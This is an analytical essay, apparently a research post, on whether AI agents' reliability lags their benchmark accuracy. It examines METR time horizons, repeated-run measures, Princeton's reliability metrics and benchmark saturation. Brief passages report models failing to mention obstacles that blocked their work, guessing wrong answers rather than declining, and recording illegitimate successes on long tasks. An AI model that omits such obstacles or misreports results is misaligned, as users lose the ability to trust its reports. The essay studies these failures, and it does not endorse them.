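METR's curve implies that after the best systems first succeed at half of all two-hour tasks, they will take nine months to reach 80% and almost two and a half years to reach 99%. Ord's estimates, about one year and four years, were longer because he used the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured by early 2025. A shorter doubling time reduces every delay, even if the shape of the curve stays the same.

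These numbers fit the lag account well. Even with no slowdown in progress, someone who needs 99% reliability could wait years for it after systems first succeed at the work half the time. But the calculation supports the lag account only if the slope stays the same from one agent to the next. In Ord's model, a single failure rate determines the delays, so they can't grow while the doubling time is steady. METR's curve can have a different slope for each agent, so evidence is needed to show whether the delay stays constant.

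If the 50% horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months but the 80% horizon doubled only every 7.2 months, then a year after GPT-5 the 50% horizon would be about 23 hours and the 80% horizon about 79 minutes. The 80% horizon's delay behind the 50% horizon would have grown from nine months to 15, and each further year would add another six. The slope would have fallen from 0.56 to about 0.34. Dependable work would keep improving, but at half the speed of the headline trend, which is the difference in rate that the stall account predicts.

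The data up to early 2025 showed no sign of this. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, a difference well within the margin of error. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes the two trends as still very similar. Fithian also found that curves with one slope shared by all the systems predicted held-out results better than curves with a separate slope for each. That supports a fixed slope, though a shared slope can also predict better because the data are too noisy to estimate 26 separate slopes. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the evidence is weakest for the newest and most capable models.

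### How precise are the delays?

The delays in the table are less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 137 minutes, the delay could be from four to 15 months. That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift both horizons in the same direction.

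Errors that change both horizons by the same factor don't affect the ratio between them or the delay. The possible error in the human timings that ErnestScribbler examined, for example, would change all of METR's horizons but neither of these measures. Changes to the tasks may matter more. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a larger set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes but lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4. Combining the new 50% figure with the old 80% one would wrongly add more than two months to GPT-5's delay.

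The slope also depends on the fitting method. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted a similar curve to METR's original data and got a steeper slope for GPT-5, equivalent to about 0.77 log-odds per doubling. With that slope, 80% reliability trails 50% reliability by six and a half months and 99% trails it by 21 and a half, almost the same as in Ord's model. METR corrected a mistake in its own fitting in March 2026, which may explain part of the difference. But most slopes on METR's newer task set were flatter, and only one of the ten leading models Zhao analysed on it had a slope above 0.69.

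The 99% figures are far less certain than the 80% ones. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a mistake in the instructions made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 99%. The 29 seconds in the table is also within the range of METR's simplest exercises, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Picking the right file is weak evidence that an agent could work on a real project for half a minute without an error.

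Different curves can be close together in the middle of the data and far apart at the ends. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared a constant-failure model with METR's method on mathematical programming problems. The two methods ranked the AI models similarly and gave 50% horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the results and does not claim that it describes how a model's reasoning breaks down.

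In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis of METR's data and switched to the curve it used, the Weibull, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means a constant rate, and lower values mean that the rate falls. The shape value was about 0.6 for the AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of seven seconds, which would take 37 months to reach 137 minutes. Ord reports an even larger disagreement between the fitted curves, with the Weibull curve giving a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. A 20-fold increase takes almost 16 months at the same doubling time. Both curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

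### When agents repair their mistakes

An AI agent can notice and fix its mistakes, as a programmer fixes bugs, but the step formula counts any mistake as failure of the whole task. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but finds and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. Its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693, the same as if its step accuracy had risen from 99% to 99.9%. A test that scored only the agent's first answer to each step would not detect this improvement.

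Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs but only two of the o1 runs. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. Because o1 solved more of the easy tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the comparison does not show how the two would behave on the same problem. An agent also needs some sign that it has made a mistake, and both models struggled more when a task gave no clear feedback.

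Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the model did, and larger models were no less affected. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Nearly all of today's leading systems reason this way, so the problem may be smaller for them.

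Lengthening a task can make its early steps harder, even before the model has made a mistake. Zhao gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. The 24-step chains were identical to the first halves of the 48-step chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to 48. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

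When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. Splitting a long job into parts may therefore help more than the step formula predicts, if someone or something can check each part's result. Zhao's tasks were artificial and the models were small, so leading agents on real projects may be less sensitive to length.

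### When failures cluster

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks has better odds on some of them than on others. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

The nine-month delay could be just as long whether failures are random or clustered, but the remedy for a user is different. An agent that makes random slips can reach 80% by making fewer of them, or by trying again if someone can recognise a good result. If the agent always fails at certain tasks because it lacks a skill, more attempts will not help. It has to learn to do some of the tasks it currently never completes before its 80% horizon can reach two hours.

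Clustering can also make agents seem less likely to fail the longer they work. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate. Its half-life is eight hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 92% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. On two-hour tasks, its overall success rate is 45%, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 34% (58% squared). The rate is higher because almost all the successes on two-hour tasks come from the easy ones, not because the agent becomes more reliable during a task.

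Ord noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao shows that it undermines the conclusion of Ord's 2026 article. With a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during each task could all produce a curve as flat as those of most models on METR's newer tasks. Fitting the curve more precisely would not show how the failure rate changes during a task.

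Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs did not establish a falling failure rate for any model. For all five leading models in the older data, the main analysis pointed to a rising rate. But that reading requires the opening steps of a long task to be as easy as the same steps in a short task, and this condition did not hold in Zhao's arithmetic experiment. METR's data could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start.

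### When longer is not harder

All these curves assume that agents fail more often as tasks get longer. That is true across the full range of METR's tasks, from a few seconds to many hours, but not within every part of it. Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems is nearly flat from about two to 30 minutes, a range that includes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That range covers almost four doublings on METR's chart, and counting each one as 3.6 months would overestimate the delay.

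Some recent models also have irregular results on longer tasks. Readers of METR's charts pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours, but on about half of those that take four to 16 hours. METR's fitted curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it passes between those results, and the horizon it gives may not describe the model's performance at any particular length. The set contains few tasks of two to four hours, and many of them involve cybersecurity, so the dip may reflect the subject more than the length. The Remote Labor Index found no link between task length and failure, which suggests that the problem is not limited to METR's tasks.

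Poor data on the longest tasks could also flatten the curve. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its newer set and estimated the rest. Random errors in those estimates mix easier tasks with harder ones, which weakens the measured link between length and failure. False successes have a similar effect. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on review, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR rescores the ones it finds, but any it misses raise the success rate on the longest tasks. A curve that is too flat puts the 80% and 99% horizons too far below the 50% horizon, which makes the wait for reliable systems look longer than it would be.

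## Is reliability improving more slowly than accuracy?

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, like the two invoice systems in the earlier example. Researchers can detect the difference by running each task several times. They then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose two systems both average 60%. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others. The second has an independent 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each system attempts every task eight times, the first will solve 60% of the tasks all eight times, while the second will do so for only about 1.7% of them.

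| System | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves each task 60% of the time | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

A mathematician whose software can discard failed proofs would prefer the second system, but an airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds would prefer the first, because trying again does not undo a wrong refund.

Testers have to estimate both scores from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of groups with at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 in this example is 100%.

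Real systems fall between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 attempts (pass^20). On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), models solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) as they did in all three (pass^3).

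### Twelve measures of reliability

The best-known evidence that reliability is lagging comes from Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems whose failures can kill people. From this they took four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they divided into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

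| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
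| | Resources | Falls towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (maximum 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
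| | Discrimination | The chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

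The final version of the study tests 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed data formats, and gave the models five rewordings of each task. They also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

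Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Most models handled tool failures well. Their stated confidence became better calibrated on average, but on GAIA their discrimination, or how well that confidence separated successes from failures, mostly got worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2% of questions correctly, but its discrimination score was only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

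Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes less. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to attempt a task, which makes their runs vary more.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, overstated the inconsistency because of an error in its formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file on the test machine or copies on the web, and it blocked both routes. The general trend held after the corrections and the addition of newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA.

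### Do the gains still look slow on another scale?

A reliability score that starts at 0.7 has less room to rise than an accuracy score that starts at 13%, so comparing their gains in points is biased against reliability. Log-odds allow for this because they don't compress gains near the top of the scale. The table compares the least accurate model in the study, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, with GPT-5.5. The figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and its *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

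| Score | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 2.7 in log-odds and reliability by 1.2, so reliability gained nearly half as much as accuracy. Measured in points, it gained about a third as much. On GAIA, accuracy rose by 2.4 in log-odds and reliability by 0.5, and reliability gained about a fifth as much as accuracy on either scale. The choice of scale therefore explains part of reliability's lag on τ-bench but almost none of it on GAIA.

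Some of the rest is due to a ceiling effect, since Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, leaving a third of the overall score almost no room to improve. The low consistency on GAIA comes instead from the formula, which gives an agent that fails a task five times out of five the same perfect score for outcome consistency as one that succeeds five times. Claude 3 Haiku failed most GAIA questions every time, and its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of all 15 agents, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.5.

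If a model family's chance of solving a task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0 and then returns to 0.64, even though it improved at every stage. A benchmark with many tasks at the middle stage will show falling consistency while users see better results.

We can check this for GAIA by using the published scores to estimate pass^2, the chance that a model solves the same question in both of two attempts. If p is the model's chance of solving a given question, one minus the outcome consistency is four times the average of p(1 − p). Subtracting that average from the accuracy gives the average of p², which is pass^2. After a correction for the small number of runs, pass^2 is about 8% for Claude 3 Haiku and about 50% for GPT-5.5. If Claude 3 Haiku solved a question once, it had roughly a 60% chance of solving it again, while GPT-5.5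 had an 80% chance. GPT-5.5 is therefore more consistent by the standard that matters to someone relying on the answers.

The predictability score has the opposite bias. An agent that always says it is 90% confident gets a Brier score of 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about when it is likely to fail. Those numbers are close to the change on τ-bench between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was better at recognising its failures there, with a discrimination score of about 0.72 compared with 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku. But higher accuracy alone would have produced much of the rise in predictability.

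Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but these two depend on it. One understates how fast reliability is improving and the other overstates it, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether reliability is stalling. The discrimination results are better evidence that it is, because an agent that always states the same confidence gets no credit on that measure, however accurate it becomes.

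In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. They therefore do not expect agents to reach perfect reliability in three years, as a straight line through their results would suggest. If they are right, the change from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 implies that a tenfold cut takes four to five years on τ-bench and about 12 years on GAIA, though two models are a very rough basis for a projection. Steady proportional progress at that rate would mean a long wait for high reliability, but it would not be a slowdown. The researchers also argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering, and they doubt that current methods will get there.

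### Newer models on repeated runs

Princeton's tracker does not yet include GPT-6 or any later model. Other repeated tests do, and they give a more favourable picture of the newest systems.

| Model in *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Average | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

On these business tasks, reliability improved much faster than accuracy between the two OpenAI models. The average score rose by 12 points, while the chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (pass^20) quadrupled. In log-odds, the average rose by 0.5 and pass^20 by 1.9. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average score but second by pass^20, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

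This result also depends on the measure. Small errors compound over 20 attempts just as they do over the steps of a long task. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 95% to 99%, its average score rises by four points, but its pass^20 rises from 36% to 82%. Pass^20 therefore jumps when a model no longer makes occasional errors on tasks it already does well. That jump is real progress for an organisation that runs the same process every day. But it doesn't show that developers have found a general way to make AI systems dependable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 22.0% on the same test.

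*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found the reverse of the Princeton pattern, with smaller models clearly less consistent than larger ones. It gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software. Even the weakest model solved 85% of the tasks at least once. The share of tasks solved on all five attempts (pass^5) was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate for the leading models, but 26.3 points below it for the small model GPT-5.4 mini.

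Both patterns make sense if a model is least consistent on tasks near the limit of its abilities. Many GAIA questions are far beyond small models, which fail them every time. Almost every model is capable of the APIFlow tasks, so the small ones sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Results within GAIA also fit this explanation. As the questions got harder, consistency rose steadily for some models and fell steadily for others, which would happen if the harder questions were further beyond the weaker models' limits but closer to the stronger models' limits.

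Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, where they must decide whether to go ahead, change course or stop. On tasks where the right decision was to change course, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on only 11%. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so running those agents again would not help much.

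### A limit or a choice of training target?

Models of similar ability differ widely on at least one measure of reliability, which is evidence against the idea that unreliability comes from a basic limit of current AI systems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

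Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the other 40 incorrectly and declines to answer the rest, it will give about 24 wrong answers. If the second answers only 4% of them incorrectly, it will give one or two. Their accuracy is the same, but a user can trust almost every answer the second model gives.

Developers can influence this by changing how they score answers. According to a post on Princeton's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, OpenAI claims that models keep inventing facts because evaluations reward guessing. On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when the guess was more likely to be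 right than wrong. The low rates for the Gemini models show that leading systems can avoid most guesses.

OpenAI's tests of its latest models suggest that reliability can improve in one respect while getting worse in another. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission can do more damage than the failure itself, because the user has no reason to check the result. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the problem. This makes it unlikely that the problem is a fixed limit of the models, although training had not removed it.

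Consistency may be harder to train than willingness to say "I don't know". Rabanser and colleagues note that calibration and safety have improved while consistency and discrimination have hardly changed. They suspect that developers have been training for calibration and safety, but they cannot confirm this because companies keep their training methods private. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* suggests one possible remedy. If a model's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is much higher than its average success rate, the model can already produce good solutions but does so only occasionally, and reinforcement learning could make them more frequent. The same paper warns that pass@k neither predicts what training will achieve nor sets an upper bound on it.

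### Small changes of wording

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell believes the problem has a deeper cause than training targets. Her essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, argues that AI systems often answer a question perfectly but struggle when it is reworded in a way that means the same to a person. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. Every model in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details.

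Mitchell concludes that any picture of the world these systems have is unlike ours. The extra detail should make little difference to a person who can solve the original problem, so a system that fails when it is added must have been relying on something other than an understanding of the problem. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions cannot reveal this weakness. If she is right, developers could keep raising benchmark scores without making their systems dependable in new situations, as the stall account predicts.

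The problem with this argument is that it uses the failures of particular models as evidence about a whole technology. The models in the Apple study predate the current generation, and only new tests can show whether today's systems still make such mistakes. Princeton's rewording test is a partial retest. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66% of its accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions, and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy.

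The improvement is not uniform. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when questions were reworded, which would reduce its score from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording lowers accuracy more on the open web because a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different search. Some of the loss may come from the test, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have changed the meaning of some questions. The formula also caps robustness scores at 1, so chance variation can make an agent look more fragile but can't raise its score above perfect robustness. Even so, the agent lost almost a quarter of its accuracy, so a single wording of each task gives an unreliable estimate of what it can do.

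## Can benchmark curves show a slowdown that is not there?

A benchmark curve can flatten while AI systems keep improving at the same pace, because the curve's shape depends on how difficult the test is. Suppose AI systems gain one unit of log-odds each year, and researchers give them two tests, one four units harder than the other.

| Year | Easy test | Gain (points) | Hard test | Gain (points) |
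|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 2% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |

The systems improved by the same amount every year, but someone who followed only the easy test would think that progress had almost stopped by year 4, and someone who followed only the hard test would think it had sped up sharply.

Scores near the bottom of the scale can mislead as much as scores near the top. The rise from six successful projects to ten on the Remote Labor Index was less than two percentage points, but it was about 0.5 in log-odds, as much as a rise from 50% to 63%. Chance could account for much of a change that small, but steady progress on a hard test also looks like a slow rise from near zero at first.

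Converting scores to log-odds removes the distortion only if a perfect score is possible. If the answer key were wrong for 10% of the questions on the easy test, the same systems would score 45%, 66%, 79%, 86% and 88%. Their yearly gains in log-odds would appear to shrink from 0.85 to 0.69, 0.45 and 0.24, entirely because of the errors in the key. Guessing has a similar effect on low scores, since a system that guesses every answer still scores about 25% on a test with four options per question. A plateau at 88% is therefore weak evidence that the systems' progress has slowed until someone has checked the questions they still get wrong.

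### One scale for many tests

Researchers can avoid relying on any single test by using an item-response model, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. In the table, the year 2 system scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and two below that of the hard test, so the tests are four units apart. Researchers can use that distance to compare a system that has taken only the easy test with one that has taken only the hard test.

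The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to whole benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives its formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ turns the difference between capability and difficulty into a score between 0% and 100%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores it has collected. On a benchmark where α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch's value for GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

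An index like this can keep rising after scores on one benchmark approach the maximum, provided that harder benchmarks exist and enough models have taken both. This fixes the problem in the table. Lewis objects that equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in capability, because the assumed curve determines the size of the steps. The next table shows the easy test's scores measured in three ways.

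| Change in score | Gain in log-odds | Gain if the curve is a normal distribution's | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.33 |

Progress is steady in the second column, slows in the third and speeds up in the fourth. All three scales put the systems in the same order, and the scores alone cannot show which scale spaces them correctly. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the same point about FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

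Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the Epoch index, since a different curve would leave the index's broad shape intact. He is more worried that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. Suppose AI progress were slowing, but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last. Small improvements would then produce large jumps in score, so progress could still appear steady. An item-response model can distinguish this from real steady progress only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks do. He suggests that an acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, could be an artefact that the two measures share.

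This objection applies equally to claims of acceleration and claims of a slowdown. But if new models kept beating old ones on tests that neither had seen in training, progress could not have stopped, however the scale is spaced. It could still have slowed, because a ranking of models doesn't show how large each improvement was.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the leaders

The top models on a benchmark often have similar scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. For each benchmark, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when noise could explain the gap and close to 0 when the gap is clear. The paper counts 0.7 or more as high.

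Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Tests with more questions were less likely to be saturated, because they can detect smaller differences between models. Benchmarks written by experts also seemed to last longer. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to show whether it helps.

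Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the leading models' scores cluster near the highest possible score, from stagnation, where they cluster well below it. Stagnation would be some evidence for the stall account, although noisy scoring or faulty questions can also cause it. The index cannot distinguish them because it treats the best score so far as the highest possible score.

A count that does require scores near the maximum is much lower. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) checked 64 benchmarks for saturation by counting how many leading models came close to the top score. It found one saturated benchmark when "close" meant within two percentage points, three when it meant within five, and six when it meant within ten. The two studies used different benchmarks, but much of the difference probably comes from how they defined saturation.

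The figure of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the margin of error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so a test with 500 questions counts as having about 22. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the saturation index is 0.77, which is high. Counting all 500 questions lowers the index to 0.003, a very low value. When they used the full count for all 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Saturation is clearly widespread, but "nearly half" is a rough estimate.

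### When progress looks too fast

Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. The simplest cause is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a test's answers and has a 50% chance on each remaining question, so it scores 60%. If the next model has memorised 40% of the answers but is otherwise no better, it scores 70%, and the whole gain comes from memorisation.

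Contamination that stays constant makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose two models have both memorised the answers to the same 20% of the questions, and their chances of answering each of the others correctly are 50% and 73%. The score rises from 60% to 78%, a gain of 18 points, where a clean test would show 23. Contamination always raises scores, but it makes progress look faster only if it is getting worse.

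Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they have to look for indirect signs that it has seen a benchmark's questions. Zhu compared models from different years that had similar overall ability. If the newer ones do unusually well on one benchmark, they may have seen its questions. He could run this check on nine of the ten older benchmarks he used to link early and recent models, and six of the nine looked suspicious. This isn't proof, since models from different years differ in other ways too. He had planned to rely on a more direct comparison between models released before and after each benchmark was published, but he couldn't do this for seven of the ten because almost all the models were newer than the benchmark.

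Developers can also raise scores by training on tasks that resemble the test, even if no test questions leak. Akhtar and colleagues think repeatedly optimising for the same test format may be one reason scores on older benchmarks approach the maximum, even when the questions stay private. They also cite an OpenAI finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly depended on whether a model's training had included the software projects behind the test. A model that has practised on thousands of programming problems may really be better at programming, but its score will overstate how much it has improved at anything else.

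The choice of tasks has a similar effect, because the tasks that a program can score are also the best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and has not been a focus of recent training. But it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

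Agreement between benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields, which many people take as support for its main chart. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, objected in a comment on the AI news site Transformer that the other benchmarks share the same flaws. Many of their human completion times are guesses, and he says the leading companies train aggressively for all of them. If he is right, ten benchmarks that agree may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

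### How the choice of tasks changes the doubling time

Time horizons avoid some of these problems. Hours have a natural zero, and a horizon has no maximum as long as testers can keep adding longer tasks. But the doubling time still depends on which tasks the testers choose, as METR found when it updated its task set in January 2026. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228.

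| Period | Doubling time on the old tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 4.6-fold a year at a doubling time of 165 days and about 6.9-fold at 131 days. The two estimates covered mostly the same models, but the new tasks widened the gap between older and newer models. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as the earliest GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 61 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time for the whole period did not change, partly because METR had not run the oldest models on the new tasks and reused their previous results.

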